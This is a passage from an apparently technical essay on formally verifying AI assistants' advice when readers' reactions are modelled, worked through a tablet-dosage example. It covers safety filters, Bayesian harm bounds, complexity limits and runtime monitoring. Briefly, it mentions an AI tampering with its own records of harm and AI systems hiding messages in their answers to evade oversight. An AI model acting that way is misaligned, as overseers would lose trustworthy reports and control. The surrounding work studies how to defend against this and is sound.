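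In the tablet example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of harm is between 0.0001 and 0.001 after M2 and exactly 0.0005 after M0, the refusal. If the tolerated level is 0.001, both replies pass, although neither could when the adult might do anything. If it is 0.0005, only the refusal passes.

The analyst may also want to know which reply is better. Among a million readers, M0 leads to 500 expected harms and M2 to between 100 and 1,000. Sending M2 instead of M0 could therefore cause anywhere from 400 fewer expected harms to 500 more, so the verdict is undecided.

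The analyst could reach a verdict by assuming a probability distribution over the range. If every value between 0.0001 and 0.001 is equally likely, M2 causes 550 harms on average, and the refusal is the better choice. But the analyst could as reasonably treat each doubling of the rate as equally likely. The average is then about 391, and M2 is the better choice. Neither assumption rests on any evidence about readers, yet the choice between them would decide what the assistant tells a million people. Keeping the whole range avoids that choice, but leaves the analyst without an answer until somebody collects data. Estimating a rate near 0.0005 to within 0.0001, with 95 per cent confidence, requires the outcomes of roughly 190,000 readers.

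We can sometimes tell which of two replies is safer even when their ranges of harm probability overlap. Suppose the main unknown is the share *q* of adults who will overdose whatever they read, and other causes add 0.0004 after M0 but only 0.0001 after M2. The harm probabilities are then *q* + 0.0004 and *q* + 0.0001, so M2 is better by 0.0003 for every *q*, even if *q* is so uncertain that the two ranges overlap almost entirely. A response model should therefore record which unknowns the replies share, because separate ranges for each reply leave that information out.

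### A million readers and one reader

If a million readers act independently and each comes to harm with probability 0.0005, the number harmed will be close to 500. Its standard deviation is about 22, so it will fall between 456 and 544 in 95% of cases. Averaging over readers makes the total predictable, and the total may be all that matters to a public authority. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues mention that regulators can set a "societal risk curve", which limits the yearly frequency of accidents of a given size.

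The averaging removes chance variation only. A probability of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, could describe three quite different situations:

- Every reader faces the same small risk.
- One reader in 2,000 is certain to come to harm, and the rest are safe.
- The response model has one chance in 2,000 of being badly wrong, in which case every reader comes to harm.

The expected number of harms among a million readers is 500 in all three cases. When the risk is the same for everyone, the assistant can truthfully tell each reader that their risk is at most 0.0005. When the harm falls on particular people, that statement is false for exactly those people, and a better reply would probably begin with a question to identify them. When the risk comes from the model, the most likely outcome is no harm at all, but there is a small chance that a very large number of readers are harmed. Adding more readers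 doesn't make this last case more predictable, because they all depend on the same model and receive the same sentence.

A guarantee for each person therefore has to hold for every type on the list, so P(harm | *m*, θ) has to be below the tolerated level for each θ. This takes the worst case over types but still averages over chance within each type. It has the same problem as a narrow action bound, because for a reader in despair the probability of harm may exceed any level the public would accept, whatever the assistant writes.

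### Widening the prediction when a person departs from the model

Roboticists have built methods between the worst case and a fixed distribution. In Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, a small drone shares a room with a walking person. The drone's model assumes that the person wants to reach a known goal, and gives each action *a* in situation *x* the probability

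P(*a* | *x*) = e^(β*Q*(*x*, *a*)) / Σ e^(β*Q*(*x*, *a*′)),

where *Q* measures how well an action serves the goal and the sum runs over all available actions *a*′. If β is zero, all actions are equally likely. If β is large, the person nearly always takes the best one. Researchers had generally read β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues treat it as confidence in the model, and let the drone re-estimate it from every observed step by Bayes' rule, using about ten candidate values. When the person does something that serves the assumed goal badly, the estimate of β falls, the predicted positions spread out, and the drone keeps further away.

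They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, comparing the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, the methods performed about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the fixed-β drones came closer to the person and arrived later. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

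The method might apply to the tablets as follows. Let *Q* be 0 for keeping to M2's limit of four and −1 for going over it. The probability of going over is about 0.00005 if β is 10, and about 0.49 if β is 0.05. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a probability of 99 per cent to β being 10 and 1 per cent to its being 0.05. It then predicts about a half per cent chance that the adult will go over the limit. The adult writes, "I've had six since lunch." After one application of Bayes' rule, the assistant assigns 99 per cent to the low value, and its prediction that the adult will go over the limit again rises to about 48 per cent. Six tablets are still below the eight that count as harm, so the warning comes in time.

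The chatbot gets a new measurement only because the adult wrote back. The motion-capture system in the experiments measured people's positions about 235 times a second, whereas a chatbot may receive no measurement between its reply and the overdose. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the drone, and the replayed recordings of people could not have reacted anyway. This assumption is tolerable for a light drone that keeps out of people's way, but not for a chatbot whose advice is meant to influence what people do.

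The safety certificate can also understate the risk. The drone's planner accepts a path if the estimated collision probability is at most 1 per cent. To calculate in real time, it replaces the probability of a collision anywhere on the path with the highest probability at any single moment, which is never larger. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on constant replanning to correct it, but an assistant cannot withdraw a sentence that somebody has already acted on.

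Bansal and colleagues use the probabilities only to decide which actions to consider. Their predictor discards every action whose probability under the current belief is below a threshold δ and treats the rest as equally possible, so the bound on actions depends on what the robot has observed. In the example with the unmodelled destination, walking straight ahead was still likely enough to stay in the set, so the robot left room for it and avoided the collision. The same five researchers pursued this approach in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021).

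The guarantee of Bansal and colleagues holds if every action that has probability δ or more for the actual person also has probability δ or more under the robot's belief. This condition is weaker than having the right probabilities. When it is met, the predicted set contains every position the person can reach by such actions, but it may miss positions reachable only by rarer ones.

Ignoring rare actions is sensible for a single robot crossing a room. In a scenario from Bajcsy's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that allowed for every possible movement had to leave the area entirely. For the tablets, however, the rare actions are the ones that matter. If harm follows M2 at most once in a thousand readings, any threshold δ above 0.001 removes the overdose from the set, and the verifier approves M2 without checking the overdose. Lowering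 δ below 0.0001 would bring the overdose back, and M2 would fail again, as it did in the worst case.

Bajcsy's thesis also relaxes the assumption that people do not react. In one scenario, a robot car merges into a roundabout and infers how a nearby driver responds to it. The car plans with a reduced set of unsafe states while the driver behaves as the model expects, and returns to the full worst-case set when the driver departs from the model. This method needs a worst-case plan that still works when a person behaves unexpectedly, and there is no such plan for the tablets.

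### Bounding harm by cautious hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues start from uncertainty about which model is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is dangerous may go against that member. Acting on the committee's highest estimate of danger is safe, because it cannot be lower than the estimate of the member who is right. Since real theories differ in plausibility, the method considers only those that the data have not made too implausible.

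Each theory has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior probability given the data so far. The cautious set for a number α between 0 and 1 contains every theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the cautious set. Here δ is a chance of failure, not the threshold for discarding actions. The result holds for all times and contexts at once, even if the data shift as the AI acts.

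The following theories and numbers are invented to show the calculation for M2.

| Theory about readers | Posterior | Posterior ÷ running total | Harm after M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all keep to the limit | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| A few misread it badly | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.0004 |
| More ignore it | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Averaging over the three theories gives M2 a harm probability of 0.00028, lower than the 0.0005 for refusing. With α = 0.2, the third theory is excluded and the bound is 0.0004, so M2 still looks better. With α = 0.05, all three theories are included and the bound is 0.001, twice the figure for refusing. The theorem limits which α the analyst can use. If the three theories had equal priors and the analyst wants 95 per cent confidence, α must be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017, which also gives a bound of 0.001. With a thousand equally likely theories, α would have to be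 below 0.00005, and almost any theory that the data had not practically ruled out could be enough to block a reply.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for data that arrive as independent samples from an unchanging source. It selects the theory for which posterior times harm is greatest. In the table that is the middle theory, with a bound of 0.0004. If more readers ignore the limit than in that theory, the bound is too low. This is consistent with the proposition, which guarantees a correct bound only after some finite number of observations and doesn't give the number. Readers who change their habits would also break the assumption of an unchanging source.

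Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, which is a strong assumption about readers. Bengio and colleagues could satisfy it in their experiment, a game with ten actions in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The truth was one of 1,024 vectors, and the agent had the full list. Over 10,000 rounds of up to 25 steps, a small α led the filter to reject almost every action, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. At intermediate values, the filter did about as well as plain averaging over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. At large α, the filter usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

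The method also assumes a process that supplies evidence about harm, though it doesn't need a hand-written definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm gets recorded. The two fit the data equally well until the records go wrong, and then the theory about records fits better. They are describing an AI that tampers with its own records, but the same distortion arises without tampering if an assistant never hears from the people it has harmed. The posterior would then drift towards theories on which M2 is harmless.

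They leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the posteriors, and how to correct for the errors of the neural networks that would have to estimate them. The bound is best understood as a target for approximations. It is useful for readers because it makes the dependence on the list of theories explicit.

### Predictions that change the readers

This section has so far treated readers as unaffected by the assistant's use of the probabilities that describe them. Economists met this problem with public forecasts. Publishing a forecast may change what people do and so make the forecast wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a correct public forecast can nonetheless exist.

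Suppose the assistant tells readers what percentage of people go over the limit on the packet, and call the published figure *x*. Without any announcement, the true percentage is 12. Readers who see a higher figure take more care, so publishing *x* changes the true percentage to *g*(*x*) = 12 − *x*/2. Publishing 12 makes it 6, and publishing 6 makes it 9, so both forecasts are wrong. Publishing 8 makes it 8, so that forecast is correct, and 8 is called a fixed point of *g*. A fixed point must exist whenever *g* is continuous and both *x* and *g*(*x*) lie between 0 and 100. The true figure cannot be below the published one at *x* = 0 or above it at *x* = 100, so if *g* is continuous, the two must be equal somewhere in that range. Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. For example, if readers suddenly become careful at any figure of 10 or more, so that the true percentage drops from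 15 to 5, no published figure is correct.

Knowing that a fixed point exists is not enough to find it. An obvious procedure is to publish a forecast, measure the outcome, and publish that measurement as the next forecast. In the example this gives 12, 6, 9, 7.5, 8.25 and so on, which settles at 8. If readers reacted four times as strongly, with *g*(*x*) = 24 − 2*x*, the fixed point would still be 8, but a forecast of 9 would produce 6, then 12, then 0, and the errors would grow. To know whether repeated correction works, the analyst must already know how strongly readers react, which is what the response model was supposed to supply.

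Perdomo and colleagues introduced the problem to machine learning in 2020 as performative prediction. As *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises their work, a predictor is performatively stable if its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. The essay objects to treating such a fixed point as the solution, and recommends that institutions engage continuously instead. It also cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on how the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices shaped traders' behaviour so that the market came to resemble the model.

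A response model for an assistant can avoid part of the circularity by taking the reply as an input, as P(harm | *m*) does. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies the case in which this is enough. It treats a prediction as an intervention that affects the person only through its content, regardless of which model produced it. In the tablets example, an adult would react to M2 in the same way whatever the assistant had said on other occasions. That is plausible for a first-time user, but much less so for people who use an assistant every day, because their reaction to M2 depends on how far they have come to trust the assistant, and that trust depends on its whole policy. A developer who measures reactions, improves the policy and deploys it therefore changes the readers whose reactions were measured.

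A prediction can stay correct after deployment and still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration, with forecast probabilities matching observed frequencies, and still have the greatest possible expected loss on the outcomes it brings about. For example, an assistant might predict that its users never read the packet, and so repeat every warning in full. Users then learn that they don't need the packet, and the prediction comes true. If the assistant later leaves out a warning, nobody notices. A verifier that checked only the accuracy of the response model would find nothing wrong, so the specification has to address the harm itself, given how people will behave once they have adapted to the policy.

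### What each treatment requires the analyst to know

To bound the worst case, the analyst must know which reactions are impossible, or be willing to exclude them, but doesn't need to know how often any reaction occurs. If the set of remaining reactions is wide enough, the bound also holds when readers' habits change, since the set already includes the reactions of a person who starts trusting the assistant too much.

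To use a single distribution, the analyst needs far more information: the types of reader, their shares, the probability of each reaction to each reply, and some assurance that all of these will hold after deployment. A set of distributions replaces the exact values with limits, which are easier to defend, but the analyst must still justify the upper limit on harm, which concerns the rare events with the fewest data. Confidence-based prediction depends on detecting a departure from the model before it does damage. The Bayesian bound depends on the list of theories including the true one and on honest records of harm.

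The two approaches can be combined. Once a worst-case proof covers every reaction inside an action bound, the only probability left to estimate is the chance that a reader's reaction falls outside the bound. This is the ε in the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound. A closely related problem, which Bajcsy and Fisac describe as open, is how to build "appropriate pessimism" into predictive models of people so that an assurance is robust without being needlessly restrictive. For the tablets, estimating ε means finding out how often people misread a limit, forget a dose or ignore what they have read, with enough observations to tell one in ten thousand from one in a thousand.

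## Theory: whether including readers makes verification intractable

Even if the analyst had all those observations and knew how often people misread a limit, forget a dose or ignore what they have read, somebody would still have to carry out the proof. Critics who call the proof intractable may mean that the calculation is too large, that nobody can write an adequate response model, or that the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. A better algorithm can shrink the calculation, but it can't supply a missing response model or settle every case of an undecidable question.

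### The size of the calculation

A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) possible texts of 100 tokens. No computer could check them one at a time, but a proof can sometimes cover them all. For example, if a few lines of code cut off every reply after 100 tokens, reading those lines is enough to prove that no reply is longer. This works because the length limit has a simple cause in the program. Nobody has found a comparably simple reason why a large language model would never write something that leads an adult to take nine tablets.

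A verifier can avoid most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ texts by waiting until the assistant proposes one, as a safety filter does. It then has to consider only that text, such as M2, and what readers may do after it. The rest of the conversation is still hard to check, because the number of possible paths multiplies with each exchange. If the analyst sorts everything a reader might do after a message into 10 kinds of reply, two exchanges give 100 paths and 20 exchanges give 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

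Counting paths exaggerates the work, though, because many paths lead to the same situation. Suppose the future depends only on how many of the sixteen tablets the adult has taken. The verifier can start from the last exchange, work out the worst outcome for each of the 17 possible counts, and use those results to do the same for the exchange before. With 10 kinds of reply and 20 exchanges, this takes 17 × 10 × 20 = 3,400 small steps. This method is called dynamic programming, and the recursive equation in Bajcsy and Fisac's game is an instance of it.

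The saving disappears if the verifier has to track much more than a count. Each additional yes-or-no fact about the reader, such as whether she trusts the assistant or has read the packet, doubles the number of situations. Thirty such facts turn 17 situations into about 18 billion, although the list of facts would fit on a page. More generally, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* shows that when a model is described very succinctly, no method can find the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. A response model written as a computer program or a neural network is usually succinct in this sense. The verifier also has to track more than the count if the assistant's next sentence depends on every earlier word, because two conversations with the same tablet count may then continue differently.

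### Readers whose state the assistant cannot see

The standard model for such calculations is the Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, a list of actions for each state, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies how hard it is to find the best policy. If the controller sees the full state, the computing time grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. If the controller has only partial information about the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such problems may require exponential time, and few computer scientists expect anyone to find a polynomial-time method for them.

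In the tablet example, the extra work arises because the assistant can't see how many tablets the adult has taken. If it could, it would need at most one best reply for each count at each stage of the conversation. Because it sees only messages, it has to base its choice on everything the adult has written, and with 10 kinds of message there are 10¹⁹ possible histories after 19 messages. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered a controller that observes nothing and has to fix all its actions in advance, like an assistant whose reader never writes back. That problem is NP-complete, so it is still hard but probably easier than when the adult replies, although the adult's silence doesn't make the adult any safer.

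Finding the best possible assistant when the human's state is hidden therefore belongs to the PSPACE-complete case. The same paper shows that, even after unlimited computation in advance, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the optimal policy while the process is running. A safety filter that intervenes only when it must is therefore probably impractical for hidden readers in general, though a filter that intervenes too often can still be safe.

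The verifier's task is easier than the designer's, because checking a policy is easier than finding one. The assistant cannot see that the adult took two tablets at lunch, but the verifier's model includes the number of tablets taken as an ordinary variable. If the assistant is a flow chart with 12 boxes, and the model has 17 tablet counts and 4 types of reader, the verifier has 12 × 17 × 4 = 816 combined states to check.

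A language model has no such flow chart. Even with billions of parameters, it is tiny compared with a table listing its reply to every possible conversation. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* deals with policies whose descriptions are short compared with such a table. Under partial observation, computing the expected result of such a policy over a finite number of steps is complete for the class PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half the cases on an extremely long list have some property.

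This hardness concerns exact answers. If a computer can run the response model, simulating about 3,000 conversations and finding no harm is enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the modelled probability of harm is below one in a thousand. This statistical bound takes little computation, but any error in the response model carries over to it. The complexity results also describe the hardest models of a given size, so the model of a particular assistant and its readers may be much easier to verify.

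### Ranges of probability

Simulation helps less when the response model is a set of distributions, because the analyst doesn't know which one to run. Puggelli, Li and colleagues proved in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013) that exact verification can still be done in polynomial time. Their method applies to Markov decision processes whose probabilities lie in convex sets, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. Ranges such as "between 0.0001 and 0.001" qualify. An earlier approach replaced each set with its corner points, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Puggelli and colleagues instead solve a small optimisation problem at each state to find the worst permitted distribution.

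With this method, a verifier can check in polynomial time whether the probability of ever going above eight tablets is below 0.001. Adding a limit such as "within 20 exchanges" makes the time grow in proportion to the number of exchanges, which is manageable for limits of this size.

The algorithm takes the worst case over actions as well as over probabilities, so the result covers every policy the assistant might follow. This avoids the problem of the hidden reader, because the worst case includes an imaginary assistant that can read the adult's mind and always picks the most harmful reply on its list. No real assistant with the same list can do worse. A developer could let any language model choose from the list and keep the guarantee. But the list must be safe even when the imaginary assistant chooses from it. A reply that suits careful readers but endangers forgetful ones would have to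 be removed, even if the real assistant always asked first.

The proof makes two assumptions that matter when the model includes readers. One is that a reaction that is impossible under one permitted distribution must be impossible under all of them. The analyst therefore cannot give the overdose a probability range from 0 to 0.001 and has to decide whether it can happen.

The other assumption is that the unknown probabilities at different states are independent of each other. Suppose an assistant writes "take two now" and later "no more today", and harm results if the adult follows the first message and ignores the second. The adult follows each message with the same unknown probability *p*, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9, so the probability of harm is *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. If the verifier treats the two probabilities as independent, it can use 0.9 for the first message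 and 0.1 for the second, which gives a bound of 0.81 that is still sound but more than three times too high.

To keep the link between the two messages, the analyst can make *p* a parameter that appears in both places. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, point out that this makes verification much harder. Deciding whether any parameter values satisfy a specification is at least NP-hard, and checking that all of them do is the complementary problem of deciding whether any violate it. People carry their habits from one message to the next, so a realistic response model will contain many shared parameters, and the analyst will have to choose between a fast calculation and a tight one.

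Sampling avoids the NP-hard problem but gives a weaker guarantee. A doctoral thesis by Badings (2025) develops methods for models whose parameters follow an unknown probability distribution. The guarantees are "probably approximately correct", meaning they hold with high confidence and up to a small error. In a simple version, the analyst draws 299 sets of parameter values from the distribution and verifies the model for each. If all 299 pass, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails for less than 1 per cent of the distribution. But the analyst has to be able to draw plausible kinds of reader, and the actual readers may belong to the part that fails.

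### Undecidable questions

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no program can decide in every case, however long it runs, whether a plan exists that succeeds with more than a given probability. The result applies to agents that act over an infinite or indefinite period and have only probabilistic information about the state of the world. An assistant that serves a hidden reader with no end date meets both conditions. If the specification covers only 24 hours and at most 20 exchanges, and the response model is finite, the question is decidable, though the calculation may still be far too large to carry out.

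A better-known argument does not depend on readers. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no function Harm(*R*, *D*) can decide, for every program *R* and every input *D*, whether running the program harms humans. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that problem undecidable in the 1930s.

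For any program *T* with input *I*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then harms people. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops. If Harm existed, applying it to the new program would show whether *T* stops. Since no program can do that for every *T*, Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can compute whether such a machine is safe to run.

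The harmful action in this proof is a single line of code, and the proof works whatever that line does. If the line printed M1 instead, the same reasoning would show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever print M1. Specifications on outputs are therefore as undecidable as specifications on outcomes, so leaving readers out of the model would not make verification decidable.

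*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response also argues that the assumption about superintelligence need not hold, because a developer could build a very capable system that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that a system's complexity may still make it unpredictable in practice.

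The theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues also concerns a control procedure that lets a program run if and only if it is harmless, but safety requires only the "only if". A verifier can approve a program when it finds a proof of safety and reject everything else, including harmless programs whose proofs it fails to find in time. Such a verifier is sound, because everything it approves is safe, but incomplete, and the halting problem does not rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible with a small but positive error rate, and a sound verifier's only errors are rejections of harmless programs. They object that formal methods work only for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that problems like epidemics and poverty are too open for such restrictions. This objection concerns how much usefulness a sound verifier would sacrifice,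 which no theorem about arbitrary programs can measure.

Including readers weakens this defence because a refusal can fail, as M0 did in the worst-case analysis. Rejection is sound only if the analyst has also proved that the adult is safe without an answer.

### Whether anyone can write the response model

The remaining claim is that nobody can describe readers well enough for a calculation to start. Andrew Dickson argues along these lines in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He points out that a proof is about a system of symbols. Engineers verified on-board software for the Mars lander Perseverance, but they proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed. For outcomes in the physical world, he expects at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He does not expect to see "chatbots that come with proofs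 that they will never misinform". A developer cannot know in advance whether a recipient will post a reply on social media, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and so cannot even tell which minds to model.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main defence is that a sound over-approximation is enough. In one of his examples, Dickson holds that judging whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that showing a virus cannot infect people only requires checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and establishing that none lets the virus in. She accepts that this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

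The virus example works because an infection has to pass through the cell membrane. Harm from advice has few such bottlenecks. The size of the packet is one in the tablet example, but the assistant seldom has that information.

Ammann, who defends guaranteed-safe methods, thinks they suit fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She considers them less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. She largely agrees with the critic about chatbots. She doubts that these methods are a promising way to build safe ones, because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable.

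Her exception for large numbers covers quantities such as the share of a million readers who take more than eight tablets. An analyst could estimate that share without describing any one reader. But the exception fails when readers share a source of error, such as a misleading phrase in a new version of M2.

Bajcsy and Fisac are more hopeful about dialogue, since their game replaces position and speed with the AI's learned internal state. But Ammann wants specifications that different people can read and audit, and a failure set inside a neural network doesn't meet that standard. Bajcsy and Fisac have shown that one can write the problem down, but Ammann doubts whether anybody could check that the result means "safe", and their formalism doesn't remove that doubt. Engineers have completed proofs with people in the model, but for far narrower exchanges than open conversation.

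ARIA's move away from machine learning follows the same boundary. ARIA had run a competition to develop the machine-learning side of a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, with an opening phase that paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on proposals. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists that part of the programme as cancelled. According to an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the tools for mathematical assurance, which had narrowly targeted the control of physical systems, would now cover a wider range of areas, including software and hardware verification. The possible demonstrations ARIA names are secure software and hardware, energy grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design, none of which is a conversation with a member of the public.

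The tools may still become useful for response models. In its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA plans for fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified software and other artifacts much faster than people can. To show how quickly agents are improving, ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that might have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If proofs can be produced that quickly, the size of the calculation will matter less. But faster proofs won't supply data on how often people triple a dose, and Dickson's criticism applies most strongly to getting that data.

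### Restricting what the assistant can send

A developer who accepts these limits can try to make the problem smaller, most directly by letting the assistant choose only from a menu of fixed texts. If the menu is M0, M1 and M2, the number of possible texts falls from 10⁴⁷⁰ to three, and researchers could test each one on real people. Combined with the method of Puggelli and colleagues, a menu gives a guarantee that holds whichever language model chooses the text. But an adult whose question the menu doesn't cover gets no answer, and may ask an assistant without a menu instead.

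Ammann describes a stricter version for AI systems that might hide messages in their answers. The system has to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too difficult to prove, one can limit the number of acceptable answers instead. An assistant that chooses freely among 1,024 acceptable wordings conveys 10 bits per message, or 200 bits over 20 messages.

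This restriction suits questions with a provably unique answer, such as "What is the shortest route through these towns?" Questions about health or money rarely have one. The restriction also limits only how far the AI can steer its reader, not what the reader does with a given answer. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to let a confined AI answer only yes or no. Even then, the effect of answering "yes" to "Can I take two more?" depends on how many tablets the person asking has already taken.

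### Short horizons with a fallback

A verifier that looks two exchanges ahead has 100 paths to check instead of 10²⁰. Dickson regards guarantees over short periods as too weak to be useful. Ammann answers with the black-box simplex architecture, which works like Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter and uses a simpler baseline controller as the fallback. The verifier checks again at every step that the baseline could still restore safety, so the guarantee has no time limit even though each check looks only about two steps ahead.

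The design then depends on having a good baseline. After one dose on M1's advice, "One or two, repeat as needed", the adult has taken at most two tablets, or four after misreading the number. Harm begins above eight, so a verifier that looked only at this first dose would approve M1, even though the overdose builds up over later doses. A proper recoverability check would test whether the baseline could still prevent the overdose. A baseline that can only stop talking could not, but a nurse who telephones the adult might. The design is therefore more promising for a hospital's assistant than for a public chatbot, although the nurse costs money and the verifier needs a model of her as well.

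### Coarse classes of response

The earlier calculation already simplified replies by grouping them into 10 kinds. An analyst can group texts as well as reactions, such as by putting every message that states a limit of four tablets into one class. Dynamic programming is possible for conversations only because of such grouping. However, messages in the same class may differ in ways that matter. "At most four in 24 hours" and "Four in 24 hours is fine" state the same limit, but some readers may take the second as a target.

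To stay sound, the analyst has to assign every wording in a class the risk of the riskiest one. If one wording leads to harm with probability 0.001 and all the others with 0.0001, the analyst must use 0.001 for all of them. Finer classes reduce this overestimate but need more data, because someone has to measure how people react to each class.

Learned classes could eventually replace hand-made ones. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, discusses distance measures that bound how differently two states behave, so that a verifier can merge similar states and keep track of the error. He reports that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume a fixed source of data. Ammann gives an example of a simplification with no error bound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the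 soft rubber of the bat by three extra springs, and this was good enough to beat most human players. A flaw in the springs can lose a player a point, but an equally convenient simplification of readers would need a certified bound, because the people it fits badly are probably the ones at risk.

### Proofs in parts

When several components interact, their numbers of states multiply. If ten people in a group chat each have a packet of sixteen tablets, each person's count can be anything from 0 to 16, which gives 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, combinations. Mertens and colleagues avoid this multiplication with assume–guarantee reasoning, in which they verify each component separately, relying only on stated properties of the others.

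Mertens and colleagues give the example of a message that passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver, each of which can fail. One proof shows that the sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1. Another shows that the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, provided collisions are that rare. A third shows that the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7, provided the broadcast is that reliable. Together, the proofs establish that the whole system delivers the message with probability at least 0.7, without anyone having to build the combined model. Mertens and colleagues prove that this method works even when the three components share unknown parameters, which is where direct verification is hardest.

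For an AI assistant, the division would put the software in one proof and the reader in another. If a new study changed the estimates of how people behave, only the proof about the reader would have to be redone. Forwarding a message would add a link to the chain.

The weakness is in the statements that join the parts. Suppose the assistant's proof shows that it leaves out the limit in at most 10 per cent of its replies, and 10 per cent of readers are forgetful. If the omissions are random, at most 1 per cent of readers are both forgetful and not given the limit. But the statement also permits an assistant that leaves out the limit only when it writes to forgetful readers, so the proof about readers has to allow for 10 per cent of readers being in that position. A more detailed statement would exclude this, but would put back some of the detail that the division was meant to remove. Also,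 a manufacturer can test a receiver against a specification, whereas the proof about the reader starts from an assumption that only experiments can support.

### Monitoring during use

The last way to reduce the work of verification is to prove less in advance and monitor the system as it runs. Delgrange notes that classical methods for constructing provably correct policies need an explicit, finite model of the environment, which makes them impractical in open-ended settings. He proposes that an agent keep measuring how well its learned model fits the world and how far it can trust its guarantees. In his example, a delivery robot in a warehouse discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklift traffic, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not report a working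 system.

Delgrange also points to a more modest guarantee, safe policy improvement. The developer keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. This could suit models that include readers, since a developer can sometimes know that M2 is safer than a refusal without knowing how dangerous either is. The guarantee does not show that the current assistant is acceptable. Existing methods also need a great deal of data and don't scale beyond small models.

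An assistant cannot observe the adult the way a warehouse robot can observe a forklift, but messages from many readers can still be used to check the response model, even if a given reader sends none. Suppose the model predicts that one reader in a hundred will write back to say they have gone over the limit. In 10,000 conversations, the service should receive about 100 such messages, give or take 20. If it receives 200, the model is wrong and the operator can withdraw M2. Withdrawing it protects later readers but not those who have already gone over the limit, and the count misses everyone who never writes back.

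## Verified systems that already model the people who receive their advice

An AI assistant gets feedback from only some of the people who act on its messages. An airliner's collision-avoidance system has better information, because it measures how fast the aircraft is climbing and can detect within seconds whether the pilot is following an instruction. Engineers have formally analyzed such systems with the pilot included in the model, as well as other machines that depend on an operator or a driver.

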